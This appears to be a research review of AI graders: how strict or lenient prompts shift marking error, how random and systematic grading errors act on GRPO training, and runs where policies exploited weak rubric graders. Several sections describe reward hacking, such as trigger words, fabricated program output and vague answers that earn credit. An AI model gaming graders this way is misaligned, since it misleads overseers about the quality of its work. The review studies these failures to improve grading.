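Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. Leniency, the share of a grader's errors that are false positives, fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 73.3% with the short one and 52.4% with the long one. This drop overstates the improvement in catching wrong answers, because leniency also falls when a grader rejects more right ones. With the minimal prompt, the average set-up made about 20 errors on the 600 answers, roughly 16.5 false positives and 4 false negatives. With the long prompt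 it made about 24, roughly 12.5 false positives and 11 false negatives. The long prompt therefore prevented about four false positives per 600 answers and added seven or eight false negatives.

The models reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. The counts below are calculated from the error totals and leniency rates for six of the ten models, with 1,200 verdicts per model under each prompt.

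| Grader | False positives, minimal prompt | False positives, long prompt | False negatives, minimal prompt | False negatives, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |

With the long prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted slightly fewer wrong answers and rejected slightly fewer right ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Closer reading should produce results like these. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss 120b made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9%, yet it accepted more wrong answers. A developer who looked only at leniency would wrongly conclude that the long prompt had made it better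 at catching wrong answers.

The long prompt also added a criterion. The grader must check that the reasoning is sound, and one critical error makes the whole response incorrect even if the final answer looks plausible. A response that reaches the right number through bad algebra could pass under the minimal prompt and fail under the long one, so some of the added "false negatives" may come from graders following instructions.

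The way the researchers set the ground truth makes this hard to check. When at least 90% of the set-ups agreed on an item, the researchers took that verdict as correct, and they settled the other 47 items by hand. Under this rule, a small minority of strict graders counts as wrong even when it has found a real fault. Total errors on the consensus items rose from 47 with the minimal prompt to 159 with the long one, while errors on the hand-checked items fell from 359 to 316. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made 85 of the 159 errors. With the long prompt they account for only four of the 60 set-ups, so both could reject an answer without breaking the consensus. The long prompt may well have caused fewer real errors than the count suggests.

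The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. Over all 600 items, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.5 had looked entirely strict on the consensus items, but it made only five errors there. Its overall leniency was 69.4%, so it is not a strict grader in general. Vaugrante and Hagendorff point out that the Gemini grader may have favored answers from another Google model.

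Reasoning effort made almost no difference to leniency, which was 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one. Kou and colleagues found that more thinking often made models read words like "some" more literally. That tendency probably matters less when a model is comparing an exam answer with a key.

### Two sentences that withheld credit

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more drastic result, using university exams that people had already marked. In the first exam, 570 students wrote code for a computer vision course, and two teaching assistants independently marked each script out of 35. Their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The researchers then had 17 open models, whose weights anyone can download, mark the same scripts, and measured how far each model's total was from the average of the two human marks.

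Each model received the question, the rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of the available marks. The normal prompt began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The harsh version replaced this sentence with a description of the grader as a harsh teaching assistant and an instruction to give the lowest score it could defend for any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric. It also included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

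With the normal preamble, the models' average errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 marks. The harsh preamble raised the average error of 14 of the 17 models to 8 marks or more, which the researchers treated as unusable. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave essentially every student zero. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. The average error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02 marks.

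To find out which sentence increased the error, the researchers kept the first one and added the other two separately and then together. The table gives the average error in marks out of 35. The human marks averaged about 26, so an error of 26.04 means the model gave everyone zero.

| Preamble | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
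| "Harsh" sentence only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| "Harsh" and lowest defensible score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| "Harsh" and no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The word "harsh" had little effect by itself, and the errors came from the two rules about withholding credit. When the researchers called the grader "fair" but kept those rules, Mistral-Small-24B was still off by 25.05 marks. When they changed "strict" to "harsh" in the normal preamble, the results changed by no more than 0.76 for any of the five models tested.

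The rule against partial credit also depended on whether a task ran correctly, which the graders could not observe. The researchers removed all program output from the students' files and did not run the code, so a grader had to judge from the text alone. A grader that resolved every doubt against the student would give many zeros. Another possible explanation is that the rule contradicted the mark breakdown, which awards points for partial work. Habibullah and colleagues tested this by removing the breakdown, which should have eased the conflict. On this exam the error grew in all five models they tried, so the cause remains open.

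Marking one rubric item at a time did not solve the problem either. On the first 100 students, it reduced Mistral-Small-24B's error under the harsh preamble only from 27.25 to 26.27, though it helped GLM-4-32B considerably. A rubric grader that judges each criterion separately, as HealthBench's does, may therefore be unprotected against a bad instruction that applies to every criterion.

### Full explanations beside a score of zero

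The researchers read the explanations from two of the harsh runs. On one question, both human markers had given a student the full 12 marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote that the student "completed most tasks correctly", listed credits that added up to 10 marks, and gave a score of 0.

That model gave 437 students zero on the question, and 86 of those zeros came with an explanation that itemised some credit. The same was true of 152 of the 357 zeros from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. In these cases the grader had found creditable work in the answer, and the instruction changed only the number it reported. The remaining zeros are harder to interpret, because an explanation that lists no credit could reflect a harsher reading of the code or could have been written to match the zero.

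### The same preamble on a second exam

In the second exam, 1,038 students took a machine learning test worth about 65 marks, and the two human totals differed by 5.13 on average. Here the harsh preamble made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better.

The seven that improved had been too generous. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B marked 10.44 too high on average with the normal preamble and 1.55 too low with the harsh one, so its average error fell from 11.12 to 5.58. A developer who tested the harsh preamble only on this second exam would have adopted it, even though it had raised the same model's error on the first exam from 4.50 to 14.91.

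Larger closed models reacted more mildly. The preamble lowered GPT-5.5's average mark by 2.6 on both exams. Its average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 on the first exam but only from 3.54 to 3.70 on the second, where its average mark was 1.23 too high without the preamble and 1.38 too low with it. A drop of 2.6 marks is within the range of human severity, since one pair of teaching assistants on the first exam differed by 3.11 marks on average over the same scripts.

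Asking for leniency had equally unpredictable effects. It reduced GPT-5.4's error from 4.69 to 2.69 on the first exam, where the model had been marking too low, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second. Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, gave 17.80 marks too many on the second exam when told in the preamble to be lenient.

### Strict and lenient instructions for yes-or-no verdicts

Many graders return only "correct" or "incorrect", with no partial credit, unlike exam marks. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as graders on this simpler task, with questions from mathematics, science and general reasoning. The grader saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and a program determined the true verdict by checking the final answer. The paper tested six extra instructions, including a strict and a lenient one, on five graders. Each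 accuracy below covers 64,824 verdicts.

| Grader | Reply | No extra instruction | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4-mini | With reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
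| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |

The lenient instruction asks the grader to award partial credit and forgive errors, but a yes-or-no verdict can't include partial credit. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B instead judged whether the attempt was reasonable, and so accepted wrong answers. They suggest that the strict instruction made Phi-4-mini doubt correct answers when it had room to reason. The second effect may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The program checked only final answers, so rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad working counted as an error.

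When Qwen3-4B replied in one word, all six instructions made it more accurate, including both the strict and the lenient one. If opposite instructions change accuracy in the same direction, a developer can't use them to adjust how generously the grader reads. Qwen3-14B's accuracy differed by only 0.08 percentage points across the six instructions. That stability helps if a careless user writes the instruction, but it also means that a developer can't make this grader noticeably more accurate by asking for strictness. All the graders in this study had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

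### Harsher scoring without closer reading

One way to tell whether a grader is reading more closely or only scoring more harshly is to check whether its ranking of the students gets closer to the human markers' ranking. Habibullah and colleagues report this comparison for Gemini Flash-Lite, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the grader and the human markers put the students in the same order.

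| Exam and setting | Average error | Average mark compared with humans | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, normal preamble | 3.34 | 1.78 too low | 0.84 |
| Computer vision, harsh preamble | 5.75 | 5.44 too low | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, normal preamble with reasoning | 2.05 | 0.15 too low | 0.92 |
| Machine learning, normal preamble | 7.53 | 5.98 too high | 0.88 |
| Machine learning, harsh preamble | 9.02 | 7.83 too low | 0.88 |

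The harsh preamble lowered the average mark on the machine learning exam by nearly 14 points out of 65, but the model's ranking matched the human ranking no better. On the computer vision question where Flash-Lite's marks had correlated least with the human markers' marks, switching on reasoning raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.88, while the harsh preamble lowered it to 0.59.

The instruction to "be strict" shifted the scale of the marks, but these figures show that the grader's reading of the code did not get closer to the human markers' overall. The harsh grader may still have read some scripts differently, because two sets of marks can match the human ranking equally well and differ on particular students.

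Asking for precision did less harm than forbidding credit, but it helped little. The researchers also tried a "rigorous" preamble that asked the grader to follow the rubric precisely and left out both harmful rules. With this preamble, two of the 13 open models they tested became unusable and only three improved, none by more than 0.11 marks.

Changing the comparison text had clearer effects on how some models read answers. Given the normal preamble and the reference solution, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked the computer vision scripts 7.35 too low on average. It read literally, and in its explanations it often penalised valid differences from the reference, such as other variable names or a different order of network layers. Without the reference solution, it marked only 1.56 too low, and its average error fell from 7.49 to 3.12. But removing the reference hardly affected that model on the second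 exam and made Flash-Lite too generous on the first, so it doesn't work as a general remedy.

Scores can also change when the reading standard stays the same. In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate how toxic sentences were. Changing only the numerical scale, for example by replacing 1 to 7 with −3 to 3, shifted the average rating by as much as 0.93 points after conversion to the same seven-point scale. They think the models read zero on the centred scale as "neutral" rather than as the scale's midpoint.

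### Training the grader on human marks

Since prompts gave such unreliable control, Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open models on the human marks. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained the models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams and tested them on students whose scripts the models had not seen.

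Training reduced the five models' average error from 5.54 marks to 1.87 on the computer vision exam, and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine learning exam. On the same students, the two human markers differed by 2.83 and 5.19. This comparison slightly favors the models, because they were compared with the average of the two human marks, which cancels some noise. But the trained models also did well in a fairer test that compared them with each marker separately.

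Training changed the spread of the marks as well as their level. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly all the computer vision students similar totals, with a standard deviation of 2.1 marks, compared with 8.0 for the human averages. After training, its standard deviation was above 7. On average, models trained on one exam also became better at marking the other, so they had learned something more general than a single answer key.

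After training, the harsh preamble had little effect. It had raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the computer vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81, but the trained version's error went from 1.89 to 1.85. Across the five trained models and both exams, neither the harsh preamble nor two milder strict ones added more than 0.32 marks to any model's error. The lenient preamble still added 1.81 marks to one model's error on the machine learning exam.

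A trained grader like this learns how charitably to read answers mostly from the people who marked its training examples. If they gave credit for vague answers, the grader will probably do the same, and an instruction in the prompt may not change that. A developer who wanted a different standard would need examples marked to that standard.

### When the answers start to change

All three studies used existing answers that nobody had written to please the graders being tested. The students were writing for teaching assistants, and the models were solving problems. The results therefore show each grader's errors on one particular mix of answers, and training a model against the grader would change that mix.

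The long prompt in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff shows why the mix of answers matters. On the study's 600 answers, it prevented about four false positives but added seven or eight false negatives. Suppose a policy learned to write twice as many of the wrong answers that the grader accepts under the minimal prompt. If the long prompt still caught the same share of them, it would prevent about eight false positives, roughly as many as the false negatives it added. It might also add fewer false negatives if the policy learned to set out its working as the prompt requires.

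About 12 wrong answers in 600 still passed with the long prompt, so the policy could also adapt to that prompt's weaknesses. An experiment with fixed answers cannot measure how quickly this would happen.

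## How grading errors act on a model in training

A grader that misjudges one answer in ten might slow training slightly or ruin it, depending on which answers it misjudges. The simplest case is random error, where the chance of a mistake can depend on whether an answer is good or bad but not on anything else about it.

### From error rates to a training signal

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how random grading errors affect GRPO. In its basic model, every answer is either good or bad, and the grader gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The grader accepts a share T of the good answers (the true positive rate) and a share F of the bad ones (the false positive rate). The difference J = T − F is Youden's index, a statistic from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, and negative for one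 that accepts bad answers at a higher rate than good ones.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so J is 0.7, and half of the policy's answers are bad (p = 0.5).

1. The average reward is q = (1 − p)T + pF, which is 0.55 here. Substituting F = T − J turns this into q = T − Jp.
2. Good answers earn T on average, which is Jp above the overall average, or 0.35. Bad answers earn F, which is J(1 − p) below it, also 0.35.
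3. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 this is σ = √(q(1 − q)), about 0.50.
4. The gap between good and bad answers, called the advantage gap, is therefore (Jp + J(1 − p)) / σ = J/σ, or about 1.4. A perfect grader would give 1/0.5 = 2.

The share of bad answers then falls at a speed proportional to (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]². The squared term is largest when half the answers are bad and shrinks when nearly all are good or bad, because training works by comparing the two kinds. Even with a perfect grader, a policy with 99% bad answers improves about 127 times more slowly than one with 50%, and a policy that never produces a good answer does not improve at all.

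### Three regimes and a coding experiment

Everything in the speed formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If J is zero, rewards carry no information and the policy drifts. If J is below zero, bad answers get more reward on average than good ones and take over.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random grading errors affect how fast a model learns but should not affect its final accuracy, as long as the grader's J is positive. Training with a grader whose J is 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

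They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random with fixed probabilities. The table shows accuracy on separate problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
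| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training changed direction where the theory predicted. The claim about where training eventually ends up remains untested, because the runs stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end.

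At a J of 0.3, wrongly rejecting 70% of good answers did less harm than wrongly accepting 70% of bad ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last bad answers disappear, but their own equations predict a faster finish for the grader with no false negatives, which did worse. The advantage gap, J/σ, is a more likely explanation. At the start, the strict grader rewards only about 4% of answers, so each reward stands out and the gap is about 1.6. The lenient grader rewards about 74%, and the gap is about 0.7. The real difference was probably smaller, because most groups of eight answers would contain no reward under the strict grader. The calculation also assumes that all the problems are equally hard.

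### When random errors do change the result

Developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of good and bad answers that depends on J, so a noisier grader leads to a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues, run with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Other features of the set-up may explain some of that drop.

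The choice of model also matters more than the formula implies. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are the wrong test because practical checkers are usually deterministic and repeat the same mistakes. They also found that some of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier study were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers in training, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

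### One kind of bad answer that gets through

In the derivation, every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted. But a charitable grader can reject blunt mistakes and still accept vague answers. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Kind of answer | Share of outputs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 90% |
| Plainly wrong | 49% | 10% |
| Vague, such as "take appropriate steps" | 1% | 95% |

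Half the outputs are bad, and the grader accepts (0.49 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95) / 0.50 of them, or about 12%. J is therefore about 0.78, and the theory predicts that training will succeed. But the policy with the highest expected reward writes only vague answers, which never tell a patient what to do. It would earn an average reward of 0.95, while a policy that wrote only good answers would earn 0.90.

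The theory fails here because J depends on the mix of bad answers as well as on the grader. These snapshots apply the same grader to different mixes of answers and do not simulate a training run.

| Good | Plainly wrong | Vague | False positive rate | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 12% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 53% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2% | 58% | 92% | −0.02 | 0.91 |
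| 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | −0.05 | 0.95 |

A developer who measured J before training would see only the first row. Watching the average reward would not reveal the problem either, because it rises from each row to the next.

Whether training reaches the last row depends on the starting share of vague answers and on how much the policy explores. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, training reinforces each kind of answer in proportion to its share of outputs times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start this is 0.50 × 0.39 for good answers and 0.01 × 0.44 for vague ones, so good answers are reinforced about 44 times as strongly. Once most of the plainly wrong answers are gone, the reward for vague answers is only 0.05 higher than for good ones, and vague answers may have become too rare for the policy to sample. Training could then stay with good answers for a very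 long time.

However, the equations treat each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so a phrase that earns credit on one can become more common on all of them. If 1% of answers are vague, 10,000 questions with 16 answers each produce 1,600 vague answers, giving the model many chances to learn the phrase. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet covers errors of this kind under GRPO.

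J can also be higher for the wrong grader. Suppose a stricter grader accepts 70% of good answers, 5% of plainly wrong ones and 2% of vague ones. Its J on the original mix is about 0.65, lower than the charitable grader's 0.78, but with this grader, good answers earn the highest reward. A developer choosing a grader for training should therefore also compare each grader's acceptance rate for good answers with its rate for the kind of bad answer it accepts most often.

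### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random errors with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the result, and added faults to the checker.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did much more damage. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound working, whereas the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

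To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger were truly better or worse than average before training, which they call the trigger's conditional advantage. They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers.

| Trigger at the start | Found in better answers | Found in worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too early | Accuracy collapses |
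| Rare | The trigger spreads and accuracy levels off | The trigger usually fades |

The vague answers in the illustration belong in the bottom right, so they might well fade. But there are reasons for caution. The phrases in this experiment appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers, so even the "rare" ones were fairly common. A triggered wrong answer earned the same reward as a right one, whereas the vague answer earns slightly more. Policies have learned such exploits in training runs with real graders.

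Egashira and colleagues also tested a lenient checker that accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, and learning stalled. When they limited the accepted range to the half above or the half below the right number, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the outcome was worse, especially for the larger model. One explanation is that the model learns from a one-sided range to guess consistently too high or too low.

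False negatives, even extreme ones, were less harmful. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that caused language-detection errors. Both learned arithmetic, though later than with a clean checker. A model that drifts towards the rubric's wording under a literal grader can likewise still give right answers. But if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model learns nothing about that topic.

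### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Repeated false positives don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing faults in a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task came with about three tests, so some wrong programs passed, and the same wrong program would pass every time. Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model with these tests and another with about a hundred extra tests per task, keeping everything else the same.

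The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on separate tasks scored with the extra tests, the model trained on weak tests finished only 0.20 points behind. Nearly half of the false positives were genuinely wrong code, but their share did not grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. The untrained model already produced these wrong programs.

One likely reason is that these faults had little in common. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, whereas a phrase like "take appropriate steps" can earn credit on many questions. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

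### What strict checking costs

Refusing credit more often can also mean rejecting more correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, May 2025) examined 226,000 model answers in mathematics that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not a false negative rate.

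The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. A competent reader would ignore these differences of form.

Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of questions, while the language models found none for 35%. So on roughly 15% of questions, the policy had produced a correct answer but got no signal from it. The problem is worst on hard questions, because correct answers to them are rare.

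Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck every answer the rule-based checker rejected. TinyV added about 6% to the training cost.

| Model trained | Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers that are hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC competition problems | 44.6% | 43.4% |
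| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came from questions whose answers are hard to check, and some scores fell slightly. The old checker was also known to fail on the training questions, so gains on an ordinary mix of questions would probably be smaller. TinyV reviews only rejections, so it can remove false negatives and add false positives but not the reverse. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false positive rate.

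Newer measurements vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In a 2026 audit by Xin, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures the audit counted. A developer can fix faults like these without letting the grader infer any missing content.

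A more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained checker far more accurate than a common rule-based one, improved the resulting model by only 0.8 points.

### The same error rate in each direction

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) directly compare the two kinds of error in *The Illusion of Diversity*. The paper is mainly about encouraging a policy to find varied correct solutions, but it includes ordinary GRPO runs with errors added to the grader. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

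| Errors added | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2% | 0.2 |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8% | 0.6 |
| 5% false positives | 47.6% | 0.8 |
| 10% false positives | 46.8% | 1.6 |

J is 0.9 in both of the 10% settings, but false positives reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as false negatives did. The exact ratio is uncertain because clean runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.46 points, which makes the loss from false negatives hard to distinguish from chance.

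Some of the difference may reflect the number of errors. In the paper's runs with its own training method, about 40% of answers were correct midway through training. At that point, a 10% false negative rate makes 4% of all verdicts wrong, and a 10% false positive rate makes 6% wrong. That would account for a ratio of only about 1.5, so false positives still seem to do more harm per error.

Fu and colleagues added these errors at fixed rates and note that their analysis does not cover errors that depend on the answer. The 1.6-point loss is therefore a poor guide to what a policy would lose under a grader that reliably credits vague answers.

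## Training runs in which graders credited content that was not there

In most of those experiments, the researchers added the errors themselves. Existing graders also make errors, which a policy may or may not learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked whether this happened over whole training runs by having stronger graders re-mark the answers that the training grader had scored.

### Two training graders and a panel

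The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It trained on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others, and each question had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

"Weak" and "strong" describe how often a grader agreed with a panel of three reference models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The panel never supplied rewards. Every 25 training steps, the panel and the training grader marked the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions, using the same rubrics and prompt. Any gap between their scores comes from how they apply the rubric.

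A grader's size is a poor guide to its strength in this sense. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller relative of the strong grader, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria. For the slightly larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, 37.1% of all medical verdicts were false positives. *QUBRIC* (2026) similarly found that, in training, a grader with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a leading commercial model. It attributes this to the fact that applying the rubric reliably matters more than general capability.

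### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the grader credits criteria that it had not credited at the previous check. Some of these new credits reflect better answers, and some are grading mistakes. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by their points, that all three panel models reject.

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three models on the panel reject the first, two reject the second, and none reject the third. The exploitation rate is 5 / (5 + 3 + 2), or 50%. The numerator excludes the second criterion even though most of the panel rejected it, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

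| Subject and training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting rate of 39% is compatible with false positives being only 10.3% of the grader's medical verdicts, because most verdicts deny credit. If the panel credits about 30% of the criteria in the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini credits about 33%, and roughly three in ten of those credits are false. The false share is probably even higher among new credits, because the grader credits clear successes at every check, so they seldom count as new.

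The rate could also rise without any increase in the number of false credits. If the policy runs out of real improvements to make, mistakes become a larger share of the new credits. The scores suggest that this explains at most part of the rise. In medicine, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's scores, training with the weak grader improved the answers only in the first half of the run.

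Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports this drop as 25% of the gain, but it is about 19% according to the paper's own scores. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

The weak grader's errors were not random. If they had been, the grader should have been good enough according to the theory of random errors, because its Youden's index on the untrained model's answers was about 0.6, well above zero, again assuming that the panel credits 30% of criteria.

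### What the weak and strong graders had wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the training graders gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
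|---|---|---|---|
| One part missing | 32.9% | Says to stop the drug and see a doctor | "See a doctor if swelling appears" |
| Too few items | about 3% | Lists three warning signs | Lists two |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Says to stop the drug and see a doctor | "Take appropriate steps" |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Says to stop the drug and explains why | "Stop the drug" |
| Related idea accepted | about 8% | Says to stop the drug | "Halve the dose" |
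| Topic match only | 21.1% | Says that swelling means the drug is unsafe for this patient | "Swelling is a known side effect" |

Mahmoud and colleagues group the first two rows as partial satisfaction (36.0%), the next two as treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%) and the last two as imprecise matching (29.4%).

Only the "inferred content" row shows charitable reading in the plainest sense, where the grader supplies a claim that the answer never makes. Many of the other cases may be carelessness. A grader that finds "see a doctor" and stops checking has made no assumption about what the writer meant, so a rule about what to infer would not get it to check the second half of the criterion.

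The grading prompt already included a rule that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, yet a third of the false credits went to answers that were missing a part. Nobody ran the experiment without the rule, so there might have been more false credits without it, but including it did not ensure that the graders followed it.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic difficulties of checking answers against rubrics, and that training produces more of them without changing their kind. That may be right, but the sorting method could also have made the mixes look more alike, because the same two models described and sorted every case and many cases fit more than one type. "Take appropriate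 steps", for example, could count as inferred content or topic match.

The sorting also assumed that the training grader was wrong. GPT-5.4 had to begin every sentence with "The verifier failed because it". Suppose the panel read "that's the end of these tablets for you, and you belong in a clinic the same day" literally and rejected it, while GPT-4o-mini accepted it. The weak grader would be right by the ordinary-reader standard, but the case would still count as inferred content. Nobody has counted how many of the 17.9% are like this.

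### A warning sign that needs no panel

Having three leading models mark every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the probabilities the policy assigns to its own words.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question. These answers tend to contain what the rubric asks for.
2. Compute how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word).
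3. Compute the same figure with the rubric removed, so that the policy sees only the question.
4. Subtract the figure in step 2 from the figure in step 3 and average over all the answers.

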